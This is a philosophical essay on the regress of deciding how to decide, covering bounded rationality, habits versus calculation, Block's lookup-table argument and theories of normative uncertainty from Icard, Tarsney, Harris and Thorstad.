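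Premise 3, which requires a rational decision about method before every rational decision, also sounds like a principle of good reasoning. A practical reliabilist would reject it simply because an agent who obeyed it could never act. But reliabilism does not always favour habits over calculation. In Greene's terms, one way of deciding dominates another if it does better in some circumstances and no worse in any. The contract-reading habit does better than calculating under the original conditions but can do worse when long contracts become easier to read. Neither dominates, so which is better depends on how often such changes occur.

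### A standard nobody can apply

A standard may seem pointless if the agents subject to it can't use it. Responding to a similar objection, Railton said that his consequentialist criterion is perfectly definite, and that it is an empirical question which ways of deciding meet it and when. He imagined a demon who punishes humanity unless people follow Kant's moral theory. The criterion would then give everyone a reason to forget about consequentialism. He thought this showed only that whether a theory is true is a separate question from whether people should accept it.

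Icard makes a similar point about the choice between acting at once and thinking first. If δ is what the agent would do without further thought and π is a way of thinking about it, the value of thinking is

(U(π) − U(δ)) − C(π)

In the example of the two offers, reading is worth 13 − 10 − 1 = 2 for a short contract and 13 − 10 − 4 = −1 for a long one. Like the driver speeding towards the fork, an agent usually can't calculate this value before deciding whether to think, but the formula is still correct for that agent. Knowing which habits of mind score well may also help a person decide which ones to cultivate, though Icard expects this help to be limited.

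A more worrying possibility is that nobody can even match the optimum. Icard cites arguments that finding the best way to use limited resources is often as hard as the original task, and that evolution would be no better than a person at finding it. If so, F(P) may be a standard that everyone fails, including people with excellent habits. Icard avoids this by making rationality a matter of degree, so that a program is rational to the extent that V is high. We can then say that reading only the short contracts is more rational than reading them all, without knowing whether another rule would do better still. Weatherson could say this too, if he stopped requiring rational people to match the optimum.

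Icard bases this on what he calls a thin conception of rationality, on which being rational is just acting and deliberating in the way that best promotes what is good for the agent. A theorist, rather than the agent, can supply the probabilities and utilities, so the verdict depends on what the theorist counts as things going well. The conception applies to people, parts of their brains and even lifeless artefacts, "so long as they can be parsed as 'doing something'", so Friedman's leaf seems to qualify too. This matters little for a general tool for assessing behaviour, but anyone who wants to call David rational and not the leaf needs a further criterion.

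## When matching behaviour earns credit for rationality

That criterion also has to handle luck, not just the example of the leaves. An agent can do what the best deliberation policy prescribes by accident, and Weatherson would give it no credit, because he wants the match to be non-accidental. One way to test whether a match is accidental is to change the circumstances and see if it lasts.

### Five ways to read the same contracts

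Five agents face the same ten contracts from the example of the two offers, five short and five long. Reading a contract adds 3 to an agent's average, before subtracting an effort of 1 for a short one or 4 for a long one. All five agents read only the short contracts and accept the same offers.

The lucky guesser tosses a coin for each contract and will produce this pattern about once in a thousand attempts. The lookup table lists the ten contracts by serial number, with "read" or "leave" beside each. The creature of habit reads any contract that is thin. In the unaware calculator, some process compares the 3 that reading adds with the effort of reading, but the agent notices only whether it feels like reading. The conscious calculator makes the same comparison deliberately and can report the result.

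Suppose long contracts become easier to read, or every payoff doubles while the effort stays the same (so reading adds 6), or somebody brings in a long contract with one page of terms and forty of photographs. In each case the agent should now read the long contracts too.

| Agent | Effort for a long contract falls to 2 | All payoffs double | Long contract, mostly photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky guesser | Reads about half | Reads about half | Reads it half the time |
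| Lookup table | Leaves the long ones | Leaves the long ones | Has no entry for it |
| Creature of habit | Leaves the long ones | Leaves the long ones | Leaves it |
| Unaware calculator | Reads everything | Reads everything | Reads it, if the process registers the photographs |
| Conscious calculator | Reads everything | Reads everything | Reads it, if it notices the photographs |

Only the agents that calculate keep up, and they do equally well. Being aware of the calculation does not change what an agent does here, but it may help the agent apply the same calculation to another decision, such as whether to inspect a used car.

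We can also ask whether an agent succeeded because its policy is good. The guesser didn't, but each calculator did, since its reason for skipping a long contract is that the effort outweighs the gain. For the agents that use a list or a habit, the answer depends on their history. If a clerk worked out the list's ten entries, they are there because they are the best ones, but a child might have filled it in at random. A habit may have survived because it worked well, or the agent may just dislike long documents.

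A good history doesn't guarantee that an agent will adapt. An employee whose firm tested the rule about short contracts succeeds because the rule is good, and the firm deserves some of the credit. But the employee may keep following the rule for years after it stops being good, and then deserves some of the blame for the failure.

The calculators are not always more rational than the creature of habit, though. If each calculation lowers the payoff by 0.3, as before, they average 0.3 less than the creature of habit under the original conditions and only 0.2 more when long contracts become easier to read. If conditions switch back and forth, the calculators do better overall only if the easier conditions hold more than 60 per cent of the time. An agent's failure to adapt should count against it only if it could expect to face the change and adapting was worth the effort.

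### The chess players and the cafeteria

*Intellectual Skill and the Rylean Regress* (2016) compares two chess players who make the same excellent move. One has noticed a tempting counter to it and worked out that the counter fails. The other hasn't noticed the counter, and is stumped when her opponent plays it. The first player seems to have decided more intelligently. (A third, who begins her analysis with a recipe for rice pudding, seems to have decided less intelligently than either.)

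If the position had been slightly different and the counter had worked, the first player would have looked for another move, while the second would have made the same one and suffered for it. The second player presumably had some reason to like the move, so she wasn't exactly guessing, but she was lucky that the counter she missed didn't work.

Noticing more is not always better. In another of the paper's examples, Billy asks Suzy whether Jill's party will be a success. Jill is a good host, but she has invited Jack, who usually ruins parties. Suzy remembers that Jack is away in Ohio and says the party will go well. She would have given the same answer without thinking of Jack, but it was smart to consider him, whereas it would have been stupid to check for an alien invasion. Similarly, a chess player with ten seconds left may be following the best deliberation policy when she doesn't look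 for counters.

Knowing what is worth considering is not enough either. The paper describes Bob, who is stuck on a puzzle about functions of rational numbers. He knows that it often helps to restate such puzzles in terms of pairs of integers, and would say so if asked, but the idea doesn't occur to him unprompted and he doesn't solve the puzzle. The conscious calculator could fail in the same way, by knowing which calculation to do but not thinking to do it.

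Schmidtz (1992), in *Rationality within Reason*, describes two people walking down a cafeteria line who stop searching at the same point for different reasons. One is a satisficer, and the other is a subtler kind of optimiser who takes the effort of searching into account.

Suppose the best meal so far rates 7 out of 10, which is the satisficer's minimum. The optimiser sees a one-in-five chance of finding a meal 2 points better, so looking further is worth 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 points. If the effort of looking further equals 0.5 points, both take the 7. If the queue speeds up and the effort drops to 0.1, the optimiser keeps looking while the satisficer still takes the 7. If nothing so far rates above 6 and a train is about to leave, the optimiser takes the 6 while the satisficer keeps looking.

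Schmidtz points out that the optimiser has to know much more than the satisficer, which weakens the apparent case for calling the optimiser more rational. The optimiser has to find the best moment to stop looking, and when we are buying toothpaste, that would take information about other brands that isn't worth gathering. A satisficer can adapt without making the optimiser's estimates. Someone who finds a satisfactory house within five minutes may reasonably suspect that their standard was too low, and raise it.

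Schmidtz insists that a rational choice is one made for a reason, which excludes the lucky guesser. But he allows that it can be rational to give up the chance to choose rationally. For example, a commuter who is late for a train grabs any blouse from the closet. She has a good reason not to compare blouses, but no reason to take that one in particular. Similarly, someone who tossed a coin because the contracts weren't worth any thought would deserve credit for deciding that way, but not for the result.

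### One sample or fifteen

Some rules fall between a fixed habit and a full calculation. They take little computation and adjust an agent's thinking to one or two conditions. Icard's computer experiment shows how much such a rule can help. Seven agents each drew a fixed number of samples, while an eighth adjusted the number according to the penalty for each sample.

Each of the 100,000 decision problems concerned a small imaginary world of five linked variables, some of which the agent could observe. The agent estimated the rest by drawing samples, which were possible states of that world generated at random according to their probabilities. It then took the action that did best across its samples. Payoffs ranged from 0 to 100, and each sample reduced the payoff by an amount that varied between problems and averaged 1.5.

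The eighth agent looked only at the price. It drew one sample if the price was above 2.5, two if it was between 1.5 and 2.5, four if it was between 1 and 1.5, nine if it was between 0.5 and 1, and fifteen if it was below 0.5.

| Samples drawn | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| 1 | 65.6 |
| 2 | 67.4 |
| 3 | 67.4 |
| 4 | 66.8 |
| 5 | 65.9 |
| 7 | 63.5 |
| 9 | 61.1 |
| Set by the rule, after paying for its use | 68.5 |

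The agents that always drew two or three samples drew about the right number for an average sampling penalty, but too few when the penalty was near zero and too many when it was high. The rule corrects both mistakes without calculating the best number. When Icard reran the experiment without a penalty for using the rule, the eighth agent averaged 70.6, so the rule would have been worth using at any fixed penalty below 3.2, about twice the penalty for a typical sample.

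The improvement over the best fixed habit is only 1.1 points, and nothing in the experiment shows that these five steps are the best ones. The rule also adapts only to changes in the number of points deducted per sample. Icard means it to reflect how much the problem matters relative to that deduction, but it does so only as long as payoffs always range from 0 to 100. Suppose that payoffs range from 0 to 1,000 and each sample deducts 4 points. This is the same problem as one with payoffs from 0 to 100 and a deduction of 0.4, with every number multiplied by ten, so the best number of samples is the same. But the rule prescribes one sample in the first case and fifteen in the second.

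Icard acknowledges that such rules don't carry over to other problems. He cites a similar rule that uses a list's length to choose among three sorting methods, which is faster than always using any one of them. That rule wouldn't help someone decide how many samples to draw. So a person who uses a rule that takes little computation earns some credit for adapting, but only to the conditions the rule covers.

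### Looking for the calculation

An agent's choices on familiar problems may not reveal whether it is calculating. In one of Icard's examples, an agent estimates a quantity using an unreliable instrument. The best estimate is an average of the quantity's usual value and the instrument's reading, weighted by how precise each is. If the usual value is 100 and the reading is three times as precise, the best estimate is 25 + 0.75 × the reading. A simple learner can learn the numbers 25 and 0.75 by trial and error without storing anything about precision. After about 100,000 trials, Icard's simulated learner did as well as an agent that calculated the best estimate.

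If the instrument is replaced with a worse one, whose reading is only as precise as the usual value, the best estimate becomes 50 + 0.5 × the reading. For a reading of 140, an agent that calculates and knows about the new instrument will answer 120. The learner will answer 130 and need retraining.

Laurence Maloney and Pascal Mamassian proposed a test along these lines, which Icard describes. An agent learns two tasks with different probabilities and payoffs. The experimenters then signal that it faces the probabilities of one task with the payoffs of the other. If it does well immediately, it probably stores probabilities and payoffs separately and combines them as needed. According to Icard, several experiments suggest that the human visual system can sometimes do this. People aren't aware of combining anything when they look at something, so the unaware calculator in the comparison of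 the five agents may be quite realistic.

A large enough table could also pass this test. The lookup table in that comparison failed because it had only ten entries. If offer A, the higher value of the contract and the effort of reading can each take a hundred values, a table covering every combination has a million entries, which would fit easily on a phone. It would still list the right choice if long contracts became easier to read or payoffs doubled, so we could not distinguish it from a calculator by changing these conditions within its range.

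### Every reply in advance

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, the philosopher Ned Block (1981) took this idea to an extreme to argue against the view that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody says. That view grew out of Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

Block imagines programmers listing every conversation that two parties could type in an hour and in which at least one of them replies sensibly throughout. The list is finite, because there are only so many words and people can type only so fast. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that starts with it and prints the next line. When the judge answers, the machine finds a conversation that starts with all three lines, and so on. It will reply sensibly to anything, but Block thinks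 it has "the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it. He would still count Martians as intelligent if their minds worked very differently from ours, as long as they did something richer than looking up replies.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block considers an estimate of 10^1500 conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, puts the number of entries at about 10^17,500. Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a view about what intelligence is, and a possible counterexample is enough to refute it.

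Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, accepts this answer but finds a use for the numbers. He calculates that the universe can hold at most about 10^200 bits. A machine that fits inside the universe therefore could not store replies for every possible conversation of even 140 words, which takes less than a minute to speak. So if a machine does well in repeated, unrestricted conversations longer than that, we can be almost certain it isn't looking everything up.

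This is reassuring about conversation but not about contracts, which a table of a million entries would cover. In a field that narrow, we would learn more from inspecting the machine than from testing it. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a forum post, points out that no finite number of tests can rule out a table, but the size of the program can, because a table needs more entries to cover more cases while a program that calculates stays the same length.

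Another objection concerns where the table came from. Block says that the machine's apparent intelligence belongs to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of it. McDermott agrees about a table that people write by imagining each reply. If an actor answered the judge live, the judge would be talking to the actor. The judge would still be talking to actors, after a delay, if a vast troupe of them recorded answers to every possible question one exchange ahead, then two, and eventually an hour ahead.

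But McDermott thinks a table could instead be derived from a program. A program that runs for only an hour can pass through only a finite number of states, so if we had one that accurately modelled a human mind, we could convert it automatically into a table that gives the same replies. He argues that if we credited the original program with beliefs and intentions, we would have no good reason to deny them to the table.

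Block could reply that the conversion removes what made the program intelligent. In a footnote he says that a machine of his kind would be just as unintelligent if it had arisen by a cosmic accident, because its processing would be just as elementary. So for him it is a side issue who or what produced the table. McDermott shows that we can't simply assume the table is stupid, and he claims no more than that. The case for its intelligence depends on a model of the mind that we would first have to accept as intelligent.

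### Does the argument carry over to rationality?

If Block is right, good behaviour under every possible change of circumstances is not enough for intelligence, but it may still be enough for rationality. Block's complaint is that the machine uses memory instead of intelligence, and when thinking takes effort, using memory is often rational. Somebody who remembers that 7 × 8 is 56 is no less rational than somebody who adds up seven eights each time, and is if anything more rational, because remembering takes less effort.

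In one of Block's examples, Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against one and white against the other. He copies each grandmaster's moves into the other game, so they are in effect playing each other. Block points out that the brilliant moves are no evidence that Jones is intelligent, especially as he got the method from a comic book. But the method guarantees Jones one point from the two games, since he must either win one and lose one or draw both. If we ignore the question of cheating, it is hard to think of a better deliberation policy for a weak player who wants to score against grandmasters. Jones's decision to copy the moves may therefore be perfectly rational, even though the moves don't show that he understands chess.

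So an agent can be rational even if its processing is elementary. But Block's machine seems to lack a goal. Jones wants to score a point, and we can judge his method by whether it gets him one. The machine prints sentences that would suit somebody with wants and opinions, but its replies can't serve its own wants and opinions well or badly unless it has some. Friedman's leaves raise the same difficulty. They adapt to changes in the light, so robustness alone doesn't exclude them from counting as rational.

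Icard's thin conception of rationality avoids the difficulty because a theorist can supply the missing aim. On a more demanding conception, the million-entry table for contracts is neither rational nor irrational, but a person who consults it may well be rational. Someone who looks up whether to read a contract because the table is reliable and quicker than calculating the answer is using it well. If they keep using it for contracts outside its range, the mistake is theirs rather than the table's.

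## Whether rationality requires a justification at every level

Someone who looks up contracts in a reliable table can explain why they trust it. The agent who reads only short contracts out of habit may be unable to explain the habit, even though it works just as well. An externalist about rationality such as Weatherson doesn't count this against the agent, because he thinks an agent can meet a rational standard without being aware of it or able to justify it. Internalists disagree because they think whatever makes an agent rational must be available from the agent's own point of view. But if a way of deciding needs this kind of justification, the justification presumably relies on a way of thinking that needs one too, and the regress returns.

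### Existing, available and rehearsed

"Needs a justification" could mean at least three things:

- Existence: at every level there is a good justification for the agent's way of deciding, whether or not the agent knows it.
- Availability: at every level the agent could give a good justification if the question came up.
- Rehearsal: at every level the agent has gone through the justification before acting.

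The agent doesn't have to do anything to meet the existence demand. The payoffs and costs of the two offers justify the contract-reading habit at every level, even if nobody has thought of the justifications, so an externalist can easily accept the demand.

The rehearsal demand is the same as premise 3 of the regress argument, except that it concerns justifying instead of deciding. The agent has nowhere to start, so the task is impossible.

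The availability demand is harder to assess. A child who can count can name a larger number than any you mention, but can't name every number. Similarly, an agent might be able to answer any single question about its methods without being able to answer all of them. But it is less clear that a finite agent can have this ability than that it can count.

### Why ask for more than a good result?

One reason to ask for justifications is Mongin's requirement of reflective coherence, that a principle should give the same conclusions when we also apply it to its own use. Mongin also points out that, in one ordinary sense of "rational", a rational person acts on good reasons, and the fact that an option is best is a good reason to choose it. It would be odd if that reason applied to choosing acts but not to choosing methods of deciding.

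An agent who calculates whether to read each contract can justify calculating on the grounds that it leaves the agent better off than reading everything. But the habit would leave the agent better off still, so the same reason supports having the habit instead even more strongly. Mongin thinks the central weakness of optimisation is this kind of imbalance between the resources it uses and what it achieves, and concludes that optimising is sometimes positively irrational. Herbert Simon had been more conciliatory, treating optimising and satisficing as two ways of being rational that suit different circumstances.

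Pettigrew (2023), in *On choosing how to choose*, applies a similar test to decision theories. He calls a theory self-recommending if it is one of the permissible options when we use it to choose a decision theory. He argues that many alternatives to expected utility theory are not self-recommending, and that this counts against them.

A bad principle can pass such a test. "Do whatever you did last time" recommends itself at every level, however bad the habit it preserves. The agent also doesn't have to carry out the test, since a theorist can apply a principle to its own use once, on everyone's behalf. Reflective coherence therefore supports the existence demand, but demanding availability or rehearsal requires another argument.

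The need for guidance is a better argument for availability. "Read a contract if reading it is worth the effort" is correct advice, but it is useless to somebody who can't tell whether reading it is worth the effort. Andrew Sepielli discusses the moral version of this difficulty, which he calls the Guidance Regress Problem, in *Should you look before you leap*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. He wanted morality to guide action, and presumed it could do so only by telling him what to do when he was uncertain. But someone given a rule for handling uncertainty about moral rules may be uncertain about that rule too, and so need another. The two rules may conflict, leaving it unclear which to follow, and there seems to be no limit to how many rules might be needed.

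Sepielli has a partial answer, which Tarsney discusses in *Metanormative Regress*. He distinguishes background uncertainty, which hardly ever goes away, from the conscious feeling of not knowing what to do, which often does. People can act once the feeling has gone, even if the background uncertainty remains. For example, Sepielli has to try when he plays an A7 chord on a banjo, but on a guitar he can play it without wondering where the strings are, although he wouldn't bet his life on being right about them.

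He admits that this explains how people manage to act, but not why doing so isn't reckless, since an overconfident driver doesn't feel uncertain either. He concludes that acting on an uncertain rule is always something of a leap, but that it is better to leap when only the rules about rules are in doubt than when the ordinary rules are, and better still when the doubt begins one level higher.

That ranking does not hold for an agent who uses up resources at each level. In the example of the two offers, an agent without the habit does better to choose without further justification after one level of calculation than after two.

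### The employee who shrugs

Internalists can also object that an agent who can't defend its method is just lucky. Suppose a manager asks two employees why they don't read long contracts. One says that reading them takes more effort than it saves, and the other shrugs. Only the first seems to deserve credit.

Whether a good result is lucky depends partly on whether it would still have happened in different circumstances. The unaware calculator notices only whether it feels like reading and cannot explain its choice, but it would still choose well if the circumstances changed. The shrugging employee may have handled contracts for twenty years and developed a feel for which ones are worth reading.

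Podlaskowski and Smith (2011), in *Infinitism And Epistemic Normativity*, describe a man who tells a colleague that it won't rain, citing only an online forecast. He has also looked outside, and is generally reliable about rain when he does that, but he doesn't quite understand why and is too lazy to work it out. What he saw surely makes his belief better justified, even though he wouldn't cite it as a reason. They add that many adults have justified beliefs without understanding what a "good reason" is.

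These examples are about beliefs, but the same seems to be true of methods. Being able to defend a method is useful evidence that its success isn't luck, especially for a manager who has to decide whether to rely on it. But an employee can have a good method without being able to defend it, or can give a fluent explanation that has nothing to do with why they skip long contracts.

### Deliberating for reasons

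Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that acting for a reason can't always require prior deliberation, because deliberating is itself something people do for reasons. Someone deliberates about a job offer because the job matters, and starts with the salary because the rent is due. If people could act for a reason only after deliberating about the act, this person would already have had to deliberate about whether to deliberate and where to start. That earlier deliberation would also be a voluntary activity, so it would need deliberation before it, and so on without end.

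Arpaly and Schroeder conclude that some processes that are neither deliberate nor voluntary must enable people to think and act for reasons. Once we accept that such processes exist, we can recognise that they are everywhere. Deliberation is a very valuable tool in difficult situations, but people use it by means of the same undeliberated capacities that it assists. (Wittgenstein and Lewis Carroll made related points about following rules.)

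Deliberation isn't always voluntary, since considerations often just come to mind. A critic who raises this as an objection concedes the conclusion, because if the regress stops at thoughts the agent didn't choose to have, then the agent's reasons don't all depend on earlier deliberation.

The argument also applies to the view that an act is done for a reason if the agent would have endorsed it on reflection, even if no reflection took place. That reflection would also have to be done for reasons, which would require further possible reflection. This version is less clearly vicious, because nobody has to carry out the infinite series. It is more like the borrowed sugar, since each act counts as done for a reason only because of the next possible reflection, and we never learn where that status originally comes from.

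The argument shows that a person can act for a reason without deliberating. It does not follow that the act is rational. Somebody who cancels a dental appointment because of a bad dream has acted for a reason, just not a good one. Arpaly and Schroeder therefore remove an objection to the contract-reading habit, but the case for the habit still has to come from its results or its history.

Another of Tarsney's arguments against internalism concerns standards that apply only to people who accept them. Suppose rationality requires an agent to choose an option only if the agent is at least 50 per cent confident that it is required. Then someone who is 47 per cent confident can notice this and become certain that the option isn't required, which seems a suspiciously easy way to settle the question. Tarsney adds that any general theory of rationality applies to everyone, including people who reject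 it. That includes internalism, since an internalist who demands an available justification at every level will presumably demand it even of agents who sincerely think the demand is absurd.

### Money in the bank

The philosopher Peter Klein defends the availability demand as part of infinitism, his theory of when beliefs are justified. As Podlaskowski and Smith explain it, a proposition is justified for someone if an endless series of reasons for it, none of them repeated, is available to that person. That person only has to follow the series as far as the context requires. The justification is always provisional, but it improves with each reason added. Klein compares an available reason to money in a bank account, which is available if its owner has a legal way to withdraw it, even if the owner doesn't know it is there.

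Infinitism, applied to methods, would make the regress real but harmless. An employee who leaves a long contract unread might say that reading it would take too much effort. If the manager asks how they know, the employee might answer that they tried reading everything for a month and got less done. The manager will probably stop there but could ask more questions, and an infinitist would say that the employee is justified partly because answers to those questions are also available.

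Podlaskowski and Smith grant that a person might have an infinite number of reasons available, but they doubt that anyone could draw on them all. Each reason in a chain justifies only in its proper place, so a person can't skip to the billionth without going through the ones before it. At one reason a second, an eighty-year life has room for about 2.5 billion, and nobody is disposed to give more reasons after they die. Long before that, most people would be disposed to guess, or to get bored and stop.

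Podlaskowski and Smith then argue that if people ought to justify their beliefs in a certain way, they must at least sometimes be able to do so. If infinitism were true, they never could, and nobody could be blamed for an unjustified belief. Podlaskowski and Smith think this is unacceptable. They also refuse to consider what we would say if we had infinite time and memory, because the regress is a problem for finite people.

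The objection is weaker for the deliberation regress than for beliefs in general. Podlaskowski and Smith allow that a single disposition might be enough if all the steps were of the same type, and in the deliberation regress they are. Suppose the employee knows that the habit is the best policy. Calculating whether to follow it would take effort without changing which contracts the employee reads, and the same reason applies against calculating whether to calculate. An employee who has seen the pattern can give this reason at the twelfth level or the twelve-millionth without going through the levels in between, much as the child can name a number larger than any you mention.

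This only works for somebody who knows that the habit is the best policy. If the manager asks how the employee knows that, the question is about evidence rather than when to calculate, and the next answer will not have the same form as the last. Podlaskowski and Smith's objection then applies again. It also isn't clear that the pattern supports infinitism, since all the answers depend on one fact about payoffs and costs, not on an endless supply of further reasons.

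### Now or later

A regress might also be harmless because nobody has to settle it before acting. Holly Smith (1991), in *Deciding How to Decide*, asked whether the regress is a problem at all. Harris (2021), in *Normative Uncertainty and Information Value*, proposes a solution he calls "when forced, do your best".

Harris considers uncertainty about norms, meaning requirements on what a person ought to do given their state of mind. In one of his examples, Ada, who is in charge of environmental policy, has to regulate emissions. She may know exactly how each policy would affect people now and in the future, and still not know how much future people matter compared with people alive today. If she picks a norm to settle this, she needs a norm about norms to pick it, a third kind of norm to pick that one, and so on. Harris remarks that we might have to accept infinitely many decision rules just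 to decide whether to pick a five-cent piece out of the gutter.

He answers that every decision is forced, because at any moment we must either decide now or continue to deliberate. So an agent has no neutral position in which to wait until its justification is complete. Assuming otherwise makes the regress look paralysing. While Ada wonders which norm to use, the emissions continue. Likewise, an agent wondering how to decide whether to read a long contract is already using effort.

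In another example, Toby has an oil fire in a saucepan, and his evidence supports the false belief that water will put it out. Harris thinks that Toby ought to throw water on it, given his state of mind. It would be strange to add that Toby should first check that he has a good way of choosing between water and a lid, since the fire would spread while he did so. Toby's own point of view matters, as internalists say, but only his view of the fire seems to matter, not his view of how to make decisions.

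"Do your best" is also a norm. Harris accepts that the regress gives us a reason to adopt some norm at some level, but he lets the level vary with context. This seems sensible, since a government minister should probably think harder about how to decide than someone looking at a coin in the gutter.

The forced choice does not guarantee that the agent stops at a good time. Suppose that each further step of thinking reduces an agent's payoff by 0.3, but the agent always expects the next step to add 0.4. By its own estimates, it should keep thinking. If the steps actually add nothing, after ten steps it has lost 3 and is no nearer a decision. So the agent's estimates of what thinking will achieve have to be roughly right, or at least improve with experience. If making those estimates takes effort, the agent will also need something like Icard's automatic check, which it uses without deliberating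 about it.

Tarsney classifies Hanti Lin's 2014 solution as a form of externalism based on adaptive rationality. In the tradition of Gigerenzer's work on heuristics, a way of deciding is adaptively rational to the extent that it suits the environment where it is used. Such a view can explain why the agent with the inflated estimates goes wrong, because its way of deciding when to stop doesn't suit a world in which the extra steps add nothing. But the agent could not have given this explanation, so an internalist is unlikely to be satisfied with it.

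### One norm without a justification

Like Harris, Tarsney begins with uncertainty about norms. He proposes a compromise in which an agent's own view of its reasons determines what is rational for it to do, but one norm applies whether or not the agent accepts it.

Suppose that Maria is 60 per cent confident in a moral theory on which eating meat is slightly better than not eating it, by 1 point. She is 40 per cent confident in another on which eating meat is seriously wrong, and worse by 10 points. One proposal, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is that she should follow the theory she considers most likely, and eat the meat. Another is that she should choose the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, which is the average strength of the reasons for it, weighted by her confidence in each theory. Not eating scores 0, and eating scores

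0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−10) = −3.4

so on this proposal she should leave the meat. If Maria isn't sure which proposal is correct, she seems to need a norm for choosing between them, and then another for choosing that one.

Tarsney uses this regress to argue against internalism, here meaning the view that whether a norm applies to an agent always depends on what the agent believes about that norm.

1. An option is rationally permissible only if some true norm permits it and that norm applies to the agent.
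2. If internalism is true and the agent gives some credence to a rival norm that forbids the option, the permission applies only with the support of a higher norm that also applies.
3. A reasonable agent gives some credence to such a rival at every level.
4. So if internalism is true, a reasonable agent may never do anything.
5. But reasonable agents may sometimes do something, so internalism is false.

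An internalist could reject step 3 if all the norms that an agent takes seriously agreed from some level upwards. Philip Trammell has proved that they converge under certain assumptions. One is that the value a norm gives an option lies strictly between the highest and lowest values that the norms one level down give it. If those values range from 0 to 10 at one level, they might range from 2 to 8 at the next and from 4 to 6 after that. Tarsney objects that My Favourite Theory doesn't satisfy this assumption, since it adopts one theory's verdict. He adds that even under Trammell's assumptions, the norms may agree only after infinitely many levels.

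This reply is less likely to work when thinking uses resources. An agent that uses resources to work out which of two methods is better can end up with less than either method would have given it, so the value of adding a level need not fall between the values of the two methods.

Tarsney stops the regress by exempting the enkratic principle, which requires people to act on their own judgement of what they have most reason to do. When they are uncertain, he takes it to mean choosing the option with the highest expected choiceworthiness, although he would accept some other versions. Maria should leave the meat even if she doubts that this is the right way to handle uncertainty. No higher norm is needed, because the principle applies to her whether or not she doubts it.

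Any exempt norm would stop the regress, so Tarsney has to explain why he chooses this one. He thinks being rational means responding appropriately to one's beliefs about what counts for and against each option. Beliefs about which choices are rational are different, because someone can believe that an option is irrational without believing that anything counts against it. So on his view, Maria's uncertainty about the ethics of meat matters to what she can rationally choose, but her uncertainty about decision rules doesn't.

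He also needs to show why we shouldn't ignore her moral beliefs as well, by requiring everyone to follow the true moral theory whatever they believe. He uses a case from Abelard Podgorski, in which somebody gives equal credence to two theories and must choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. On one theory the first outcome is worth 1 and the second −2, and on the other theory these values are reversed, so each theory gives the gamble an expected value of −0.5. But suppose that the first outcome will happen if the first theory is true, and the second if the second is true. Then the gamble is certain to be worth 1, yet a requirement to follow the true theory forbids it, whichever theory is true. The enkratic principle correctly recommends the gamble.

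### Doubt and effort

Tarsney's argument concerns agents who think instantly and without effort and know every logical truth, but can still be unsure about morality. He acknowledges that step 2 may fail when deliberation takes time or effort, presumably because an agent may sometimes ignore a doubt that would be too hard to resolve. So the regress that motivates his compromise is less of a problem for people than for his idealised agents.

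He nevertheless thinks that if externalism is true of those agents, it is true of us. Internalism is the more demanding view, and it would be odd if its demands applied only to those less able to meet them. He also argues that as the effort of thinking shrinks to nothing, what is rational for us should approach what is rational for an unlimited agent, with no sudden jump at the end. The two offers follow this pattern. As the effort of calculating whether to read falls from 0.3 towards zero, the calculating agent's average rises from 10.7 towards the 11 that the habit brings.

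The enkratic principle gives sensible results in that example. An agent that already has the expected value of each option should take offer A when the contract is long, even if it isn't sure that expected value is the right way to compare options.

But if the agent doesn't have those values, exempting the principle from doubt doesn't make it effortless to use. Maria's calculation took one line because she already had all the numbers she needed. Someone who had to find them would have to decide how long to spend looking, and the deliberation regress would start again. The exemption helps a limited agent only if the principle is a standard the agent can meet without calculating, not a procedure it has to carry out. On that reading, Tarsney's compromise stops this regress the same way Weatherson does.

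Unlike an unlimited agent, a limited one doesn't immediately believe everything that follows from its other beliefs. Suppose the terms of a long contract imply that it is worth 16. If the enkratic principle covers everything that follows from the information the agent has been given, the agent should accept the contract unread, but that doesn't help an agent that hasn't worked out the contract's value. If the principle covers only what the agent has concluded, the agent should take A. The second reading is more plausible, but, as with Greene's practical reliabilism, it makes what the agent should do depend on the agent's beliefs about how much effort reading takes, even when those beliefs are mistaken.

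The two standards can also disagree about a good habit. Suppose a conscientious employee believes that reading every contract would be better for the firm, but keeps putting the long ones aside out of a habit formed over years of experience. The firm would in fact be worse off if they stopped. The employee is rational if all that matters is matching the optimum, but irrational by the enkratic principle every time they put a long contract aside.

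The employee might instead think that putting long contracts aside is better for the firm, and that nothing else counts for or against it, but have come to believe that following any habit they can't justify is irrational. The enkratic principle permits this employee to keep putting them aside, because their worry is about rationality, not about what there is reason to do. So the compromise protects an agent from its own doubts about method, but not from a mistaken belief that the method is doing harm.

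There may be no single correct verdict on the conscientious employee. Tarsney mentions, but does not adopt, a view on which norms of each order have their own "ought" and no further norm settles conflicts between them. Thorstad has a similar view about the time and effort that thinking takes, and would judge putting the contract aside separately from the thinking that led to it.

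## Judging the act, the deliberation and the choice of method separately

Thorstad argues that judging acts separately from the thinking behind them makes the regress harmless. He thinks any solution should identify which decision problem a limited agent faces (whether P, F(P), a later problem or the limit of the whole series), show that this problem usually has a rational answer, and explain how someone with a limited mind could face it. Conlisk's advice to work with P and F(P) doesn't meet these demands, because it gives modellers a convenient place to stop without showing that agents stop there.

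Thorstad wants the same solution to deal with Knight's remark about rational irrationality. In his example, a traveller uses a sensible method to search for a hotel but ends up in a barely adequate room after passing over a much better one a mile too far away. Thorstad rejects two common explanations of that booking, both of which people have also used to answer the regress.

### Acts that inherit their rationality

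Herbert Simon wrote in 1976 that "behavior is procedurally rational when it is the outcome of appropriate deliberation". On this view, the booking is rational because the search that led to it was rational. Thorstad calls this approach indirection and reports that most researchers who study limited agents have followed Simon.

Some economists treat the regress as one enormous problem that combines acts, methods, ways of choosing methods and so on, and they look for its best option. On this view, anything that option leads to is rational. If the best option is to search by minimum requirements, it is rational to book whatever room the search produces and irrational to think any further about how to search.

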